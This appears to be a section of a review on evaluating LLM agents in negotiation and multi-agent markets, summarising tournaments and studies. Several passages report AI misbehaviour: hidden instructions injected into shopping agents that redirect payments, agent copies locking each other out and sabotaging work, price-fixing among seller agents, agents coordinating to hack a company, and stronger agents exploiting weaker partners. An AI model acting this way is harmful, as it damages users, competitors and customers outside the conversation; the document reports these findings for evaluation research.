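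But RL's low match rate makes it look worse than it was. With few shippers, it still earned about as much as RL2, which nearly always found a partner. When RL did find a partner, its margin averaged about $250, compared with about $145 in the balanced market. R was matched 94% of the time and lost money on average. Match rates have the same weakness as agreement rates, since an agent can raise them by giving money away.

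RL2 trained against rivals and received a positive reward only if it won the match. It kept its partners but earned little, especially as a shipper. In that role it made $788 per round in the balanced market, while the other eight agents made between $1,039 and $1,125. In one traced round, it opened at about 94% of the highest price it could pay, and its counterparts accepted immediately.

The researchers blame a mismatch between training and use. One of RL2's inputs describes how well its other negotiations are going. RL2 trained on one negotiation at a time, so this input always had the same neutral value. In the tournament it had up to nine at a time, but the researchers kept the input neutral because RL2 had never seen any other value, so RL2 couldn't take its other negotiations into account. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't yet retrained RL2 to test it. RL2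 also lost points in training whenever a rival won the match, which could have taught it to overpay.

The results also depended on the agents' role. When carriers were scarce, 28 of the 36 pairs of agents differed significantly as carriers and none did as shippers. An evaluator who looked only at shippers in that market would have found no evidence that the choice of agent matters.

The simplest carriers did worst in this tournament. MiCRO is also very simple and did well in ANAC's scenarios, but it wasn't entered here, so the two results don't conflict. R concedes on a schedule and accepts any permitted price on its last turn, whereas MiCRO stops conceding if its opponent stops.

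### Small language models and a slow computer

The researchers then tested nine open-weight LLMs from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each model played 40 rounds in each role alongside R, OPT2 and ML2. Against OPT2 and ML2, the strongest of these three, the models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none.

They beat R in four comparisons, all as carriers, but two of the wins mean little because those models beat R mostly by failing to trade. One found a partner in 38% of its rounds and the other in about 3%. Carriers without a partner score 0, while R averaged −$61.

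The model with the 3% match rate was the largest of the three DeepSeek-R1 distillations tested, which are smaller models trained on the full R1's output. Its 70 billion parameters did not fit in the memory of the researchers' single graphics card, so it ran slowly and nearly every response hit the 90-second limit. The two smaller versions found partners in at least 90% of their rounds. The hardware and the time limit therefore caused the failure, which should not count against the model's bargaining.

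Llama 3.3, also with 70 billion parameters, had the highest average profit of any shipper in this comparison, at $1,264, though its lead over R, OPT2 and ML2 could be due to chance. None of the nine was a frontier model when the paper came out, and the researchers tried only one prompt. In TERMS-Bench, 12 more recent LLMs all beat simple rules, so this result shouldn't be extended to current models. The researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops negotiation software for this industry, and disclose this as a possible conflict of interest. They published their code and data, so others can rerun the tournament with stronger models.

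### Shopping among many sellers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested stronger LLMs in a market that Microsoft researchers built. An agent searches for a restaurant or a building contractor on behalf of a customer, chats with agents that represent the businesses, and pays for one of their proposals. The customer's utility is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price and *V* is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone wants dishes that cost $20 on average, from a restaurant with free parking, so *V* is $40. An order for $18 is worth $22 if there is parking and −$18 if there isn't.

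Comparing the agents with three baselines and an optimum shows where they go wrong. The first baseline picks a random business that sells the right items, and the second picks the cheapest business that does. The third picks randomly among businesses that also meet the other requirements, and the optimum is the cheapest of that group. With an ordinary search function, the leading models beat the first two baselines but not the third. When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the optimum. These two models could therefore talk to businesses and choose between them quite well, and most of their shortfall came from searching.

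When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from 3 to 100, total customer utility fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

They also tended to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and Bansal and colleagues reported that it had a 10 to 30 times advantage over later proposals. A business could therefore gain more from replying quickly than from lowering its price. A test with a single seller could not reveal this tendency. Taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm, so an evaluator should include a better offer that arrives late and measure how much the customer loses when the agent accepts an earlier one.

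Some businesses in the experiment cheated, using fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected all payments to the cheating business. Honest businesses lose those sales, and a test that measures only customers' utility doesn't count their loss.

### When only some people have the better agent

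Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents in a market for real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then traded over the company's Slack without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The company ran four copies of this market with the same people and belongings, and only one of them counted. In two copies, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest Claude model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same object, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12.

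People represented by Opus also made about two more deals each. Giving everyone Opus might not increase the total number of deals, because buyers compete for the same objects and an Opus user may just be buying them before a Haiku user can. The market that counted was all Opus and had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199. To tell whether a better agent creates value or takes it from others, an evaluator has to compare whole markets as well as the people within one.

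The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus received an average rating of 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

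### Copies that get in each other's way

Agents with a common goal can also fail as a group. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight LLMs in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3, which won Bergemann and colleagues' bargaining tournament, achieved only 17% of the best possible group result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50%.

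Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several such failures among Claude models. In one experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Each agent held some facts that the others lacked, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' errors came mostly from failing to share information or act on it.

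In another experiment, up to 80 agents wrote a computer game together. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed many changes to the shared code, but these often conflicted and few were accepted. Opus 4.8 got most of its changes accepted, but its agents rarely edited each other's files. An evaluator who counted only accepted changes would have mistaken this for cooperation. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

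A version of the no-negotiation baseline works for teams too. In one comparison, 45 agents working together found 266 security flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used four times as much computation and could search anywhere. In the parts of the code assigned to the separate agents, both groups found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computation.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time, which can overload a shared resource. In a test with a limited job queue, agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

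Conflicting instructions led agents to sabotage each other in a test by Anthropic. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but in some of these one agent had first locked the others out. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end. A score based only on how the conflict ended would leave out the damage agents did before then.

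### When sellers cooperate

Evaluators should not always want agents to cooperate. Suppose several sellers offer the same product, which costs them €10 per unit. Of 100 customers, half would pay up to €20 and half up to €14. If the sellers set prices in whole euros and compete, they undercut each other down to €11. If they agree not to undercut each other, they might charge €19.

| | Price | Customers who buy | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
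|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | €11 | 100 | €100 | €600 | €700 |
| Sellers collude | €19 | 50 | €450 | €50 | €500 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which undercutting the others means defecting. A test that counted only the sellers' payoffs would score the high price as successful cooperation, although customers lose €550 and the combined payoff of sellers and customers falls by €200. That €200 is what the 50 customers who no longer buy would have gained, plus the sellers' profit on those sales.

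Anthropic ran a pricing game of this kind with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, since competing sellers with the same costs also end up at the same price. The level of the price matters more, and an evaluator can measure it as

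degree of collusion = (*p* − *p*_c) / (*p*_m − *p*_c)

where *p* is the actual price, *p*_c the price under competition and *p*_m the price that a single seller without rivals would choose. In the example these are €19, €11 and €20, which gives 0.89. Running the same market with simple programs that always undercut each other would provide an estimate of *p*_c.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* used an auction with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat. Nothing in the prompt suggested coordinating. Another LLM read the records and gave each game a score out of 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, both from 2025.

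The messages leave little doubt that sellers tried to fix prices, but the percentages are less reliable. The judge was o3, which was also one of the models tested. There were no programmed sellers for comparison, so the scores don't show how far prices rose above the competitive level. The agents' prompt also assigned risk checks to another system, which may have made them less careful. In some games the judge gave a score of 9 or 10 to a buyer and a seller who had agreed on a price. Such an agreement can be unfair to the other bidders in a sealed auction, but in most markets it's ordinary bargaining.

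Coordination between agents can harm outsiders in other settings too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. It predicts that getting agents to cooperate without colluding will be difficult.

An evaluator can test whether a model distinguishes cooperation from collusion by using two versions of the same game, one where the agents jointly gain by using their resources better and one where they gain at the expense of customers who aren't in the conversation. A model that cooperates equally readily in both will do well on most tests of cooperation, but a firm that lets it set prices could end up in a cartel.

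## Whether cooperative agents do better

In 2015, after six years of ANAC contests, Baarslag and fellow organisers warned against building agents that are too cooperative, because uncooperative agents exploit them. A 2025 competition run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) seemed to show the opposite. In more than 180,000 negotiations between LLM agents, those instructed to be warm and friendly did better on most measures than cold ones.

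### What "nice" meant at ANAC

Baarslag and colleagues gave their warning because human emotions play no part when programs negotiate with each other. A person might turn down a good offer from a rude partner, but an agent in ANAC's main league receives only offers, so the only way to be nice to it is to concede. The 2011 results fit the warning, since the finalists that conceded least to a linear Conceder got the most utility against it.

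But the organisers warned only against being *too* nice. CUHKAgent, the 2012 winner, tried to avoid being exploited, but it also used reinforcement learning to make its proposals as acceptable as possible to the other side. HardHeaded, the tough agent that won in 2011, would have lost its lead if the ranking had included self-play.

### A contest between prompts

In the MIT competition, people wrote instructions for an LLM instead of programming an agent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 254 agents haggled over a used table in the preliminary round. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, which made 38,612 negotiations for each scenario in the final.

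All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. A standard opening instructed the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow the entrant's advice, so the differences between agents came mainly from their prompts. The organisers scored what each agent gained for itself, the joint value it created, the impression it made on its counterpart, and the number of messages it needed. Each side gained nothing if talks over the table or chair failed, and got 500 of a possible 3,500 points if talks over a contract failed.

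To measure warmth, the researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised being friendly and understanding the other side. GPT-4.5 also rated dominance, which covered being assertive, opening with ambitious offers and making favourable counteroffers. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts as a check and mostly agreed with GPT-4.5. Both ratings describe what the entrants asked their agents to do, which may differ from what the agents wrote or offered.

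### More deals on worse terms

The researchers estimated how much each extra point of warmth changed an agent's results when dominance stayed the same. The table shows these estimates multiplied by 50, to compare two agents half the scale apart in warmth.

| Scenario | Deals reached | Average gain | Effect of 50 more points of warmth | Effect in completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | $37 | +$6 | −$6 |
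| Chair | 68% | $28 | +$3 | −$1 |
| Job contract | 69% | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the $1 loss on the chair. They are sizeable compared with the differences between agents. In the rental scenario, 226 points is slightly more than one standard deviation of the agents' averages. But warmth is a poor predictor of how much an agent gains in any single negotiation, because warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in gains.

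Warm agents gained more overall because they reached more deals. By a calculation from the published estimates, 50 extra points of warmth raised the deal rate by roughly 10 percentage points in the final's scenarios and 20 in the preliminary round. In the rental scenario, the warmer agent gained about 280 points per negotiation from the extra deals and lost about 56 from worse terms.

Warm agents also achieved higher joint value and made a better impression, but mostly because they reached deals more often. Nearly every completed job contract was worth about 4,300 points to the two sides together, so an agent could raise its average only by failing less often. The counterparts, which were also LLMs, gave completed deals an average rating of 5.6 to 5.7, and an extra 50 points of warmth raised that rating by at most 0.02.

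The paper later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Walsh's article on the published version for MIT's business school, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, includes the trade-off, reporting that aggressive agents could sometimes get strong terms when they made a deal, but that more of their talks broke down. The school's press release, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (MIT Sloan, 2026), presents warm agents as consistently better and leaves out that they got worse terms.

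### Friendly words and generous offers

How warmly a negotiator speaks is separate from how much it concedes in its offers. A dealer can warmly refuse to go below €1,000 for the lathe, or rudely agree to €900. The MIT prompts often combined the two. One agent, Mr. Nice Guy, had a warmth rating of 95 and instructions to thank its counterpart often and offer whatever would help the other side most. Selling the chair in one negotiation, it opened at $100. The buyer mentioned that a shop sold similar chairs for $120 and asked for a price closer to that. Mr. Nice Guy replied with $90 and eventually accepted $80.

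The press release contrasts two other agents, a ruthless one called The Art of the Deal and a friendly one called Therapist 2.0. In the sample negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues published, both were selling the chair and both opened at $150. The Art of the Deal insulted the buyer, came down to $140 and got no deal. Therapist 2.0 came down in steps to $126, added a cushion and made the sale. Therapist 2.0 was friendlier and also conceded more, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The buyer could have bought a chair from the shop for $120, so Therapist 2.0 succeeded partly because the buyer overpaid.

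The dominance ratings give some evidence that firmness alone didn't drive counterparts away. In the final, agents with more dominant prompts reached deals about as often as others, and they got better terms on the chair and the job contract. Coldness, unlike assertiveness, seems to have prevented some deals. But a prompt's dominance rating is a rough measure of the offers an agent makes, and two agents with the same rating could have conceded at different speeds.

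The worse terms don't prove that warm agents conceded more, either. A warm agent may reach deals with difficult counterparts where a cold agent would fail, and these deals are likely to be poor. In the preliminary round, 50 extra points of warmth added about 21 deals per 100 negotiations and $6 to the average gain. If the extra deals were worth about $28 each to the warm agent, compared with $53 for the others, they would explain the whole drop in its average per deal, even if it bargained as hard as the cold agent in the other deals. An evaluator could check this by comparing warm and cold agents only against counterparts with which both reached a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues have promised to release the transcripts, which would make the comparison possible.

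Entrants wrote their own prompts, so warmth was also not assigned at random. One entrant's whole prompt was an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible. GPT-4.5 gave it 0 for warmth, and as a seller it refused to move from $200, although its only alternative was to sell the chair back to the shop for $40. It failed because its instructions were bad, yet it counts as evidence against cold agents. More careful entrants may also have been more likely to mention rapport, in which case warmth would partly measure prompt quality. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to analyse its goals, limits and possible concessions before negotiating, so preparation may have mattered more than warmth. Some entrants also succeeded by manipulating the other model's instructions.

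### Opponents, scores and failed talks

The MIT results show the pattern ANAC's organisers warned about. In the rental scenario, an agent with 50 extra points of warmth scored about 230 points more, and its counterpart scored about 325 more. Among completed deals, warm agents lost about as much as their counterparts gained. Warm agents still did better overall than less warm ones because far fewer of their negotiations failed.

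Another difference between the contests is that MIT's overall ranking included the counterpart's impression of the agent, while ANAC's usually depended only on the agent's own utility. MIT's scoring would help a warm agent win a prize, but it can't explain why warm agents also gained more for themselves.

A more important difference is what an agent loses when its offer is refused. ANAC's agents could exchange thousands of offers and give in just before the deadline, so an agent that held out could often still get a deal. In the MIT competition, a refusal could end the whole negotiation. The agents had instructions reminding them that they could walk away, and 25% to 37% of their negotiations failed. In the chip-trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a player whose proposal was rejected lost only one turn, and the Bayesian agents earned the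 most even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

The value of the alternative to a deal matters for the same reason. Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating even if the other is cold. Warmth would also help less if the warm agent had a good alternative, because it would then lose less when talks failed. In the rental scenario, the advantage of warmth would disappear if failed talks were worth about 2,280 points instead of 500, assuming the agents behaved the same.

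Using GPT-4o mini may have made warmth look more useful than it would be for current agents. In TERMS-Bench, this model failed to close nearly half of the possible deals, while 12 newer models closed at least 95%. If a newer model reached agreement in 97% of rental negotiations, on the same average terms as in the MIT data, it would average about 2,655 points. If extra warmth then prevented every remaining failure but lowered the score by 90 points per deal, the average would fall to about 2,632. The 90-point reduction might be smaller or larger for a newer model, but preventing failures can add very little when so few negotiations fail.

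The 157 people who entered both rounds submitted colder and more dominant agents, on average, after seeing their preliminary results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure caused the shift. But warmth had raised the average gain in the preliminary round, so the entrants may have drawn the wrong lesson, perhaps by looking at the terms of their deals instead of at the deals they lost.

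### Separating tone from offers

It is unclear why warm agents reached more deals. Their counterparts may have responded to the friendly tone, as people do, or the warm agents may have conceded sooner. Warm agents also asked more questions and could have used the answers to find acceptable terms. A 50-point increase in warmth went with about one more question in every five messages. Conceding sooner would fit ANAC's assumption that emotions play no part between programs, but a response to tone would contradict it, at least for programs trained on human text.

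An experiment could separate tone from concession by letting a program choose the offers and an LLM write the messages, as Mell and Gratch did with fixed phrases and human partners. It would need four versions of the agent:

| | Warm messages | Cold messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow concessions** | warm and firm | cold and firm |
| **Fast concessions** | warm and soft | cold and soft |

The program must ignore the text it receives, so that a friendly reply to a warm message can't change its next offer. A second program should block any message that hints at a different price, because "I'm flexible on this" is a small concession. Agents in all four versions should also ask the same number of questions, or the experiment won't separate the effect of tone from that of information. If warm and firm agents reach more deals than cold and firm ones, tone has an effect of its own. If only the speed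 of concessions makes a difference, the MIT result is explained by offers rather than tone.

The counterparts should include several LLMs and at least one classical agent that reads only offers. Tone can't affect the classical agent, so any difference in the results against it would reveal a fault in the set-up. A large enough sample would be cheap to run. Results of individual chair negotiations had a standard deviation of about $31, so detecting a $3 difference would take roughly 1,650 negotiations for each version. Vaccaro and colleagues paid about $0.39 per thousand chair negotiations with GPT-4o mini. At that price, all four versions together would cost less than $3, though newer models would cost more.

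Aggressive instructions had no clear effect in Anthropic's market for real goods, which hints at what such an experiment might find with stronger models. But participants chose their agents' styles themselves, and the market was small enough that an effect of the size found at MIT could have gone unnoticed.

### Capable agents create more and take more

An agent that is good at increasing the joint gain may still treat its partner badly. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models to see how capability affects both the joint gain and the treatment of partners. They measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The agents played in groups of up to ten, where they divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to spend a shared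 budget.

More capable agents raised the joint gain but also took more from weaker partners. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of current leading models. Suppose two equally capable agents create 100 points and get 50 each. A stronger partner might raise the total to 120 but keep 75, leaving the weaker agent with 45. The weaker agent's user would have done better with a less capable partner, even though the joint gain rose by a fifth.

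Differences in capability mattered more in some games than in others, and they mattered least in treaty bargaining. Giving a model more computation for reasoning did not reliably improve its bargaining. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be a better partner, or that more reasoning will make it a better negotiator. To test whether a strong agent benefits its partners, the evaluator can compare what a weak agent gets when paired with the strong agent to what it gets when paired with another weak one.

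### When cooperation can spread

Vaccaro compares the MIT result with Axelrod's tournaments, where "nice" strategies, meaning those that never defect first, did well. But Axelrod's players exchanged no words, so his result is about moves, as ANAC's is. It also depended on repeated meetings, while the agents in the MIT competition kept no memory between negotiations and could not reward or punish each other later.

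Axelrod's payoffs show why being nice is not enough. The table gives the row player's total over ten rounds.

| | Against Tit for Tat | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

In a population of only Always Cooperate and Always Defect, the defectors score more whatever the mix. If Tit for Tat replaces Always Cooperate, it outscores the defectors once it makes up about 6% of the population. Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat are both nice in Axelrod's sense, but only Tit for Tat stops cooperating with a player that exploits it, so ANAC's warning about being too nice applies to Always Cooperate.

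*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulates populations of LLM agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents with higher scores are more likely to produce copies that replace others. The study tests four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6), each with three kinds of prompt. When the starting population was balanced and agents made no mistakes in play, ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt favoured cooperative outcomes.

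Outcomes depended heavily on the starting mix of agents and on the model. With an uneven starting population, up to 77% of outcomes for Gemini 2.5 Flash were aggressive. For GPT-5.4 Mini, 70% were cooperative when it was prompted to revise its own work. Which company made the model was a better predictor of the outcome than the model's generation, so an evaluator can't assume that results for one company's agents hold for another's, or that newer agents will be more cooperative.

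Mistakes also remained a problem for every model. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, they then keep taking turns punishing each other, and their average falls from 3 points a round to 2.5. Adding noise changed outcomes by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that improvement could be due to chance. Agents that bargain in free text can easily misread an offer or a promise, so a test of lasting cooperation should include misunderstandings and measure whether the agents recover from them.
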